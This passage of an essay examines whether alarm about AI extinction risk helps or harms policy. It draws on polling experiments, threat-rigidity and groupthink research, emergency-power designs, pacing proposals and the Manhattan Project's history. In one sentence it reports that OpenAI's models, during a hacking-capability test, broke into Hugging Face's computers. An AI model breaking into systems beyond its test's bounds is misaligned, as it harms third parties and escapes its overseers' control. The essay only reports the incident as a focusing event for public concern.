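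Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, reached a similar ranking with a better design. Its randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026, measured willingness to act after participants read about one of several harms. Environmental damage scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which is a problem for any strategy based on fear. The lab also wants campaigners to succeed, and in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised evidence that they could use immediately.

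People aren't necessarily most willing to act on the issues that worry them most. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) report that people in the lab's research were most concerned about AI-enabled warfare, and infer that warfare is the most likely cause of protest. But environmental damage ranked first on the lab's index of willingness to act.

People can give extinction a low ranking and still care about preventing it. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, who thought that preventing extinction deserved far more resources than it gets. The median American put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%, but people thought it would have to be about 30% before prevention became the highest priority. Many people therefore seem to recognize the danger and still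 put other problems first. They could support moderate safety measures, but seem unlikely to support measures that would require a society to put safety above everything else.

These experiments are evidence of how strongly voters might press governments for costly safety measures. They are weaker evidence about developers, whose leaders have known the arguments for years and can delay a model themselves. A message that doesn't persuade the public could still persuade the few dozen people who decide when training starts.

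Neither study tested messages about losing to a rival country. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines covered AI's risks and benefits, and none of Trippenbach's six themes was a race with China. The closest was weapons of mass destruction, which did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The studies therefore can't show whether presenting a rival as the threat cancels the effect of presenting AI as the threat. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to see one message, the other, or both, and then have them choose between a delay for safety and a national lead in AI.

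### Did the warnings make people less worried?

Some supporters of AI safety claim that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years while warnings of existential risk multiplied. They attribute these figures to the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey, among others, as evidence that concern was holding steady at around 60%. The foundation did its interviews in June 2025, so a two-year fall would have to come from a comparison with an earlier poll, and differences in the question or sample could explain much of the gap.

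Even a real fall in concern wouldn't show that the warnings caused it. Millions of people started using chatbots over the same two years, and they may have become less worried because they found them useful and rather ordinary. Existential headlines raised concern about catastrophe among Hoes and Gilardi's participants, which suggests that warnings have the opposite effect.

The more modest claim that the early warnings didn't hold the public's attention has better support. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked briefly when AI scientists and company heads signed a statement on the risk in May 2023, but remained very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose after news reports about a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot. The authors acknowledge that search data are volatile.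 Their data also end a year before the surge of attention in September 2026.

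## How alarm improves and degrades decisions

Even a short burst of public attention, like the one that followed the May 2023 statement, can change policy if somebody has a workable proposal ready. This is one of the main arguments for mobilisation rhetoric, public language that cites a threat to call for urgent, collective and exceptional effort. Critics answer that urgency makes people decide badly. Both sides rely on claims about how groups and governments behave, and researchers have tested several of these claims.

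### Windows for new policy

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon proposed that governments adopt new policies when three things coincide: people are paying attention to a problem, someone has worked out a solution, and politicians have a motive to adopt it. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that these three "streams" occasionally meet in a policy window, which is often brief. *POLICY STREAMS AND “WINDOWS” OF OPPORTUNITY*, a textbook account, quotes Kingdon's warning that people who miss one window have to wait for the next.

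Alarm can draw attention to a problem and give politicians a motive to act, but it can't supply a solution. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, point out that attention can shift dramatically without a similar change in policy, because policymakers must also be willing and able to solve the problem. Designing a solution usually takes longer than the attention lasts, so people who already have a proposal are at an advantage, even if it fits the danger badly. For example, if a mayor warns that the dam above a town is cracked, a salesman who has spent years urging the town to buy flood sirens may win a contract while the crack goes unrepaired.

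Windows for policy change often follow what political scientists call focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* explains that these events can reveal future harms as well as present ones, though their influence varies over time and across policy areas. Extinction can't serve as a focusing event, so people who warn about it depend on smaller incidents. One came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, many people became far more alarmed as they learned the details.

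### Unfamiliar risks and the burden of proof

Most people pay little attention to dangers they haven't experienced. Justin Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) found that Americans bought more flood insurance in the year after a flood hit their community, and that demand then gradually fell back to its old level. Demand also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that weren't flooded but shared a television market with those that were. News can therefore partly replace experience. Nobody will learn about extinction from experience, so people who want society to take it seriously can rely only on warnings.

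A vivid warning can also make people overestimate a danger, and Gallagher's results suggest that the effect fades. A government that acts on a warning therefore has to create a rule or an institution while people still care.

Alarm may also shift the burden of proof from governments to developers. A government normally has to show that a product is harmful before restricting it. Medicines are an exception, because the manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. People who want similar treatment for frontier AI argue that loss of control might be irreversible. If only a catastrophe could conclusively prove the danger, a government that waits for proof will act too late.

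One way to put the burden on developers is to require a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. thezvi finds this the most interesting of several options for pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up) but admits it would be the hardest to implement. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, takes nearly the opposite view in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026). He wants regulators to intervene only against "proven, empirical risks at the frontier" and to leave most uses of AI alone.

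Frazier's rule suits products whose faults appear early and do limited damage, but it suits loss of control badly, for the reason already given. A duty to prove safety is also flawed, because nobody knows what would prove that a model more capable than its examiners is safe. How much proof the regulator demands therefore matters at least as much as who has to provide it, since a strict regulator might reject every model and a lax one might accept any well-written document.

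### Knowing that others are worried

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, thought the statement would help mainly by building shared awareness that coordination is needed.

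A public statement of alarm could matter in a trust problem, where each side holds back only if it expects the other to. Suppose every company's leaders are privately worried but believe that their rivals are not. They will all race, although they would all prefer to pause. A private letter to each leader wouldn't fix this, because none of them would know what the others had read. A public statement signed by Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI could help, because each company can see that its rivals have seen it too.

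However, signing takes little effort, and worried people may want different things. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, signed but said he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Many of Barrett and Dannenberg's students did less than they had pledged. Shared awareness of a threat also can't solve a prisoner's dilemma.

Actually stopping would send a stronger signal. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, argued in August 2026 that it was no longer rational for anyone to work on capabilities at a frontier lab, and that if one lab decided to stop, others would find it easier to follow. thezvi didn't agree that the danger had become so great, but was much less sure of this than two weeks earlier.

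### The argument from honesty

Some people defend alarm as a matter of honesty, whatever its effects. They argue that a person who believes AI may kill everyone, and keeps quiet to avoid causing a panic, misleads the people who would bear the risk. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, signed the pacing statement and then explained where he differed from its tone. He put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at around 40%, and described the figure as "very approximate vibes". If he had signed without comment, readers could have taken the statement's milder language for his own opinion.

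This is a good argument against asking experts to hide their fears, but it doesn't justify every way of expressing or acting on them. Someone with a duty to disclose a belief must also disclose how uncertain it is, and has no duty to choose the most frightening words or ask for exceptional powers. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei urged readers to acknowledge uncertainty and said that the search for evidence of danger must be able to find evidence of its absence, a principle Frazier praises. Honesty also rules out threat inflation, the presentation of a threat as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports.

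### Threat rigidity

In 1981, the organisational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton published an influential account of how threats affect decisions, which Psych Safety summarises in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. When something threatens the vital interests of a person, a group or an organisation, they take in less information and rely on fewer sources. Control also moves to fewer people, higher up the hierarchy. Both changes make those under threat more likely to fall back on whatever response they know best.

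Rigidity can be the right response to a threat. If conditions are changing gradually, a response that worked before will probably work again, and a small group of leaders can carry it out quickly. The paper predicts that rigidity is harmful mainly when conditions change so much that past experience no longer applies. Many developers expect roughly that kind of change from AI.

Frontier developers are most practised at building better models and releasing them. If the theory is right, a frightened company may therefore speed up even when it fears AI itself. Governments have familiar responses too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up development of artificial general intelligence.

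According to Psych Safety, readers often forget the second half of the theory. The theory predicts that a group will close ranks behind its leaders if it thinks the threat comes from outside and that it can win. If the group blames its own failings or expects to lose, the theory predicts that cohesion will fall, dissent will appear and leaders will lose control. The threat-from-rival frame fits the first situation closely. A warning that a company's own models may escape its control is nearer to the second, and might encourage debate inside the company instead of suppressing it. That difference would be important, but it is a deduction from the theory, which draws on earlier studies and no new data. Much of the evidence about individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s.

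Later evidence is mixed. In one experiment, 27 three-person teams worked on a complex planning task, and some were warned that the oxygen level in the room might fall. It never did, but the threatened teams processed less information, held fewer group discussions and helped each other less, and their leaders became more controlling. This is good evidence for the short-term effect. But a survey of 229 IT professionals in eight countries found that threat rigidity was associated with negative emotions and sabotage but, unexpectedly, not with less team learning. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four decades of this research and found that scholars had often strayed from the theory's assumptions and done little to develop it. Which threats make people rigid, and under what conditions, remains an open question. We can reasonably expect a frightened organisation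 to narrow its discussions, but it is harder to say how much its decisions will suffer.

### Groupthink and its tests

In the early 1970s, the Yale psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea of groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group want so much to agree that they stop examining the alternatives realistically. He argued that they censor their own doubts, put pressure on dissenters and come to believe that the group is unanimous, morally right and unlikely to fail. Janis developed the theory from American foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, which he compared with successes such as the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added stress from an external threat to the conditions that produce groupthink. If he was right, a leader who tells a loyal team that survival is at stake may discourage the criticism the team needs.

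Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed tests of groupthink theory. A study of 19 international crises supported part of the theory, since American presidents and their advisers got worse results when their decision process had more defects. But a detailed comparison of ten historical cases by Philip Tetlock and colleagues found only weak links between groupthink and either cohesion or a provocative situation. Faults in the group's structure and procedures predicted groupthink much better. A separate analysis by Clark McCauley also didn't find that time pressure predicted groupthink. The missile crisis was extremely threatening, yet the advisers who settled on a naval blockade weighed their options carefully.

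Laboratory studies had similar results. In Esser's review, group cohesion mattered little, but groups with directive leaders usually shared fewer facts and considered fewer solutions. Poor procedures also had some effect. A jury in a drug-trafficking trial avoided groupthink even though most of its supposed causes were present, and the researchers who studied the jury credited its methodical way of working.

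Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992), in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, tested threat more directly. They asked 60 groups of three students to solve a problem about a slow assembly line. To create a threat, they told some groups that a camera was filming them and that classes would watch the recording if the group worked badly. To create cohesion, they gave some groups a name and had the members list what they had in common, while the others listed their differences. Coders scored each solution from 1 to 7:

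| | Members listed their differences | Members had a shared identity |
|---|---|---|
| Low threat | 2.32 | 3.40 |
| High threat | 3.87 | 2.39 |

The threatened groups without a shared identity did best, and clearly better than the threatened groups with one. Threat therefore seems to have made some groups try harder and others decide worse. In a further experiment, groups with both a threat and a shared identity did better if the researchers gave them an excuse for failing, which suggests that members had been protecting the group's image at the expense of solving the problem. The result bears on AI companies whose staff strongly identify with a mission, but should be applied with some caution because fear of looking foolish on video is very different from fear of extinction, and the students in the threatened groups didn't consistently report feeling more threatened.

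Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, surveyed 108 employees in 30 company teams about a recent crisis. Janis's symptoms of groupthink fell into two sets. Self-censorship, rationalisation and pressure on dissenters were associated with poor decision-making, as he predicted. Belief in the group's morality, unanimity and invulnerability was associated with better decision-making and better reported performance. Team members who had come through a crisis successfully may have remembered it as a time of unity, and the questions measuring the second set weren't very consistent with one another. Still, these results give little reason to fear team spirit in itself, and a leader who announces the answer before the discussion looks like a greater danger.

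### Visible action, failed warnings and lasting powers

Urgency also favours measures that people can see. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A politician who wants credit for responding to an alarm therefore has reason to choose a highly visible measure over a more effective one.

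Frazier sees something like this in proposals from legislators in Utah and Washington to have AI companion services remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are using AI. He notes that nobody knows whether the reminders would work and that people might learn to ignore important notices. Worry about extinction didn't produce these bills, but the same thing could happen with frontier AI, where a famous company's delay is easier to see than better monitoring inside it. Visibility does have one advantage, because rivals can respond only to restraint they can observe.

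Warnings that don't come true can make people ignore later ones. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher rate of false alarms. Unlike warnings about extinction, tornado warnings are frequent and people soon learn whether they were right, but the danger to credibility is similar.

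How much credibility a forecaster should lose after a quiet period depends on what the forecaster said. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. One forecaster says that a real danger would have a 5% chance of causing disaster each year. After five years without a disaster, the listener should still think there is a 44% chance that the danger is real. A second forecaster says that a real danger would have a 90% chance of causing disaster within five years. After the same five quiet years, the listener should put the chance that the danger is real at only 9%. Many people don't reason this carefully, and they may lose equal trust in both forecasters. If people prevent a disaster, the warning also looks like a false alarm afterwards.

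Amodei wrote in his January essay that "some of the least sensible voices" came to dominate the earlier debate about AI risk, with demands that went beyond their evidence. He thought the mood had swung from too much focus on risk in 2023 and 2024 to too much enthusiasm from 2025. Those voices' loss of credibility could explain part of the swing, but so could a new American administration and the commercial success of chatbots.

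Powers that governments take in an emergency can outlast it. Ole Wæver, a founder of securitization theory, warned in 1993 that states could exploit securitization to expand their power without justification. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that threat-based language can sustain a constant sense of crisis, which justifies more surveillance and control. AI makes this problem harder because, unlike a war, the danger has no obvious end. Knowledge of how to build dangerous models will remain. Some controls may rightly last for decades, which is a reason to pass them as ordinary laws that courts and elections can check.

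### Deciding before the emergency

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that people can still think in an emergency, because they can do the thinking beforehand and practise the result. When someone's heart stops, a bystander trained in resuscitation can start at once because doctors have worked out the steps and the bystander has rehearsed them. Scarry's other examples include mutual-aid agreements between Canadian farming communities and Switzerland's shelters for its population. She treats the constitutional rule that a legislature must authorise war in the same way, as a procedure that citizens chose calmly and that leaders shouldn't discard in a crisis.

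If frightened people fall back on what they know best, as the idea of threat rigidity suggests, it makes sense to rehearse useful responses in advance. An AI developer could practise shutting down a training run, for example, until it was as familiar as starting one. But people can rehearse only for emergencies they foresee, and using a well-drilled response in an emergency it doesn't suit could be worse than hesitating. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends borrowing from crew resource management, which teaches airline crews to share information and speak up to the captain. This prepares people for surprises better than a fixed drill because they practise working together.

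Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, was more concerned with how emergencies end. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposed that a president should be able to declare an emergency alone for only a week or two. After that, the legislature would have to approve it, by majorities that rise with each vote:

| Period after the president's initial declaration | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|
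| First two months | More than 50% |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every further two months | 80% |

After six months, just over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency, so the government would have to persuade even its opponents that the danger was continuing. The rising majorities allow a fast start and directly address the problem of powers that outlast their cause. But they don't improve the first decision, and Ackerman designed them for terrorist attacks. Under the same rules, a small minority could end a pause in AI development while the danger was still growing. Anyone who applied his idea to AI would have to choose whether to require the rising majorities for a pause or for continued development, because a small minority could stop whichever one required them.

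Expiry dates are a simpler remedy. Frazier wants AI laws to include them, along with a requirement to collect data on whether the law is working. Without that data, legislators have nothing new to consider when the law comes up for renewal. Renewal can also become routine. Under American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it, yet presidents have kept extending the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Ackerman's rising majorities would make such renewals much harder. An expiry date also creates a risk that a measure the public needs but has stopped thinking about will lapse.

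### Assigned dissent and agreed triggers

Janis recommended assigning at least one group member to argue against the favoured plan, which makes disagreement respectable and ensures that someone looks for flaws. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), found that people who sincerely disagreed stimulated more and better solutions than those assigned to play devil's advocate. Colleagues can easily discount an objection when they know someone was assigned to make it.

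Even real disagreement may not help if people are already frightened. Three studies of group conflict found that members who felt threatened held more rigidly to their first opinions than members who saw the task as a challenge. An organisation would therefore do well to hear its dissenters early, before the pressure peaks, and to protect people who already disagree rather than have to appoint a dissenter. The groupthink experiments also suggest having leaders keep their own preference to themselves at first and making members answer for the decision afterwards. Esser describes an experiment in which accountable groups found it harder to agree, spread influence more evenly and made better, less risky decisions. A second experiment found similar benefits among men but not among women.

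A trigger agreed in advance commits people to a response before they know when they will need it. A developer might promise to stop training if a model shows a specified dangerous capability in testing. Then, when a rival is close behind and an expensive model is almost finished, the developer doesn't have to argue about whether that capability justifies stopping. A trigger can also help people who warn of danger stay credible, because they have said what would justify action and needn't declare an emergency until it happens.

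Someone still has to decide whether the condition has been met. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoted their companies' promises to pause under certain conditions, and told them it was time to do so. They didn't agree to pause. A company that judges its own condition has an interest in reading it narrowly, so an outside judge would help. Precise wording makes a condition harder to evade, but it can leave out dangers that its writers didn't foresee.

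### Risk management and planned pacing

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would avoid many of these problems by treating AI as a risk to manage continuously, with less emphasis on enemies and emergencies. They point out that governments can require developers to report on training and test results without declaring a crisis, as regulators already do in pharmaceuticals and aviation. They admit that under this approach people may come to feel permanently and vaguely insecure, monitor their own behaviour, and accept as normal risks that they should have refused. They also think governments would probably need existential-threat framing to start registering, monitoring and controlling every AI model above a certain capability.

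Ordinary policymaking may also be too slow. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond expects that full automation of AI research would bring an improvement comparable to the step from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours, instead of every three to six months. At that pace, a regulator that takes a year to write a rule would be far too late. Hammond bases this estimate partly on recent trends, which may not continue, but even a much smaller acceleration would strain normal procedures. According to thezvi, sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come down to how fast people expect progress to be. The choice between risk management and emergency measures seems to be one of those disagreements.

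Supporters of planned pacing want to design stronger measures while there is still time. Danny Sawyer, who works at Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. The Decoder reports that he signed the statement anyway because he considers a planned approach better than a panicked response to a crisis. His reasoning should appeal to people who doubt that a slowdown is needed now, since a frightened government might impose one regardless, with less care. It also fits Kingdon's finding about policy windows that a proposal has to exist before the public demands one.

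The argument is weaker if a crisis is unlikely, or if having the tools makes governments too eager to use them. A mechanism that can slow every leading developer gives considerable power to whoever controls it, and thezvi concedes there are reasons to worry about this. The reply is that a company racing ahead alone would also have great power, with fewer people to restrain it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who signed the statement, envisions a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than in 2026.

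Hammond's version would use a provision of the Defense Production Act that lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with some protection from antitrust law. The companies would share safety practices, report incidents, pay for independent testing and agree on a procedure for delaying together. Before an emergency began, they would then have a rehearsed response, outside evaluators and a reason to expect restraint from one another. Hammond would address China only after the American companies had learned to coordinate.

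## The atomic bomb and the safety of nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a government building a dangerous technology because it feared a rival would build it first. The refugee scientists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned the American government that Nazi Germany might make such a weapon, and Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, also refugees, gave the British government a similar warning. In 1942 the United States moved from research to production in what became the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. After the war, the American armed forces had to decide how much readiness to give up to keep the bombs safe.

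### Two fears in 1942

American fear of a German bomb peaked in the summer of 1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, wrote in June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about the German programme, so he assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own and might have started earlier. The assumption was reasonable, since Germans had discovered fission, but it also suited Compton, who wanted his programme to move faster. At about the same time, German officials concluded that a bomb would take too much effort during the war and kept their research small.

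The other fear that summer was about the weapon itself, and the danger would have been the same whoever built it. At a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If fusion released enough energy, it might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss this with Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, later the laboratory's chief theorist, calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense" but thought Teller deserved credit for raising it.

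Fusion can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared these two rates in a secret report in 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made pessimistic assumptions. In one version, any two nuclei that came close enough to touch would react, and each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, all of it as useful heat. They compared this gain with the energy that hot electrons lose as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.

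Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the report called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the surrounding air to only a few million degrees. The report's three physicists still conceded that their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, and that burning might spread in some way they hadn't considered. In the 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found it less likely than the report had assumed. The report's reassurance was correct, but the first bomb test, Trinity, had taken place in July 1945 without those measurements.

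### The threshold nobody can confirm

The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959 and reported that he had set a limit on the acceptable risk. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, and Nautilus both give the limit as three in a million, but Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so the larger figure amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths and the smaller one to fewer than 800.

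The origin of any such number is also unclear. Kent finds nothing in the 1946 report that would yield a probability. When he asked Bethe in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. In the 1970s, however, Bethe had said that Buck completely misunderstood Compton. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe as insisting that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities". Kent infers that Compton probably did state the figure, because he never corrected Buck's account. That is plausible but not conclusive, since Compton died only three years after her account appeared.

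If Buck's account is right, a laboratory director chose an acceptable chance of ending human life, and no public body reviewed that choice. Kent argues that a limit of three in a million would have been far too lax. He calculates that, to be consistent with ordinary radiation rules, the risk of global catastrophe would have to be no more than about one in a million billion a year, even if future generations counted for nothing. A wartime leader might accept more danger than a radiation regulator. Kent's main recommendation, which doesn't depend on the exact limit, is that people with no stake in an experiment should help set the limit well before it takes place.

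The physicists estimated the threat better than Compton's reported number suggests. They identified a mechanism, calculated its strength under pessimistic assumptions and stated what they didn't know. But a mistake would have been impossible to correct, so there was good reason to measure the reaction first. In March 1946, before the first underwater test, the physicist Percy Bridgman warned Bethe that the argument for running even a slight risk seemed "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. Bethe (1946) discussed the danger to air and water in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that month, and the test went ahead in July.

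Hitler heard about the danger too. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, hadn't given a final answer on whether a chain reaction could be kept under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted". However, Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* attributes Germany's retreat from the bomb largely to logistical problems. There is no good evidence that fear of destroying the world slowed either the German or the American project. The American project didn't have to slow down, because Bethe's calculation reassured most of the physicists before anyone had to give up time or money.

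### When the German threat disappeared

Fear of a German bomb should have faded as evidence came in. Britain had a spy in German scientific publishing, Paul Rosbaud, and could easily follow Heisenberg's movements. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had seen no sign of the factories a bomb would need and had concluded that the German programme was not making progress. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) says that British scientists knew this in the summer of 1943 and made little effort to alert their American colleagues.

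In January 1944 Groves agreed that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion" while any definite possibility remained. He had a point, because failing to find a secret programme doesn't prove that none exists. However, hardly any evidence could meet his standard before Germany surrendered, and a threat estimate that can't fall with good news is a poor guide to when a project should stop.

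Other officials had begun to speak of the race as over. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was telling some of them that it had been in one. In November, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an Allied mission to inspect German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon.

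According to Arjun Makhijani, the planners apparently rejected Germany as the first target as early as May 1943, without the scientists' knowledge. Minutes from that month record a preference for the Japanese fleet, partly because the Germans could have learned more from a bomb that failed to explode. Most of the scientists kept working on what they understood as a defence against Hitler while the officials above them were already considering another use.

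The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 memoir, says that General Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of that year, once it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the familiar story that Rotblat left for purely ethical reasons is too simple, and that it apparently wasn't public until Rotblat told it four decades later. Groves's remark is easier to believe, because he testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the time he took charge of the Manhattan Project.

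Rotblat gives several reasons why his colleagues stayed on the Manhattan Project. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would damage their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. None of these reasons depended on the threat of a German bomb, so they still applied after that threat had gone. A project that starts in response to a threat can acquire other purposes, and people who want it to end when the threat does would need to write that condition down at the start.

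Some of the Chicago scientists argued for restraint. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building the bomb so quickly. They predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the bomb was first used, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

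The Franck Report argued against a surprise attack on Japan whether or not international control of the bomb was possible. If control was possible, a surprise attack would make other countries distrust an American offer to give up the weapon. If it wasn't, the United States should delay revealing the bomb, because it needed five or six years to build a large stockpile and every month of secrecy would extend its lead. The report proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island in front of foreign representatives. The second argument doesn't support this proposal, because a public demonstration would have shown rivals almost as clearly as an attack that the bomb worked.

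James Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June 1945, but an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the Nuclear Museum. A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, did consider a demonstration but concluded that no technical test would convince Japan to surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The government therefore considered at least one alternative, though it did so quickly and relied on men who had spent years making the bomb.

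On 17 July, the day after the Trinity test, Szilard and 69 co-signers wrote in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) that the danger of an atomic attack on the United States during the war had been "averted". They asked President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on detailed, public terms, and argued that America's lead gave it an "obligation of restraint". Truman almost certainly never saw the petition. Two later lists in the petition's archive file sort the signers into important and unimportant and record when they left the project, which suggests that officials considered retaliating.

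### Plans for international control

Both appeals were meant to prevent an arms race. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, published a plan for doing so. David Lilienthal led the committee's technical advisers, and Oppenheimer was the most influential of them. The Acheson–Lilienthal report rejected a treaty in which countries would promise not to build bombs and would admit inspectors. Reactors and enrichment plants could serve both peaceful and military purposes, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions while that government ran the plants itself.

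The report proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every plant capable of producing bomb material. Countries could still run small research reactors under licence. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. If a country seized one of the authority's plants, the others would know at once and have many months to respond before that country could build a useful number of bombs. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no seizure would give one side a monopoly.

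Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban first and the destruction of all existing bombs within three months. He also refused to give up the veto. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July while the talks went on. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

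Each proposal asked the other side to accept the risk first. Under Baruch's proposal, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own work while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could verify that the Soviet Union wasn't building its own. Baruch's terms on punishment and the veto made agreement harder, and some historians blame them for the failure. Franck and colleagues had thought that only a lack of trust could prevent an agreement, not a lack of desire for one.

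*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* is less hopeful. It argues that Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for extraordinary measures, and that Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. If he was determined to have the weapon, a better sequence of steps wouldn't have saved the plan. On this evidence, the warning that the bomb threatened humanity never fully convinced either leader, and Sears counts the episode as a failure of macrosecuritization.

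In 1965, someone asked Oppenheimer about talks with the Soviet Union to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He said they were "twenty years too late" and should have begun the day after the Trinity test, according to Nautilus.

### Adoption and lock-in

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, published in January 2026, treats Oppenheimer's problem as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to give up before people agree that it is dangerous. The political scientist Florian Rabitz finds a similar problem in international rules on technology. Early on, uncertainty and unequal capabilities keep countries from cooperating. Cooperation becomes easier later, but by then lock-in limits what it can achieve.

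The history of ideas about the bomb roughly fits this account. Deudney's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* finds that proposals to remake the world's political order dominated the debate from 1945 to about 1960 and flourished before the superpowers had large arsenals. In the later Cold War, experts argued mainly about how many weapons deterrence required. But Deudney also lists treaties that cut the arsenals, countries that gave up nuclear weapons and others that chose not to build them. Lock-in has therefore kept the bomb in existence without stopping governments from limiting it.

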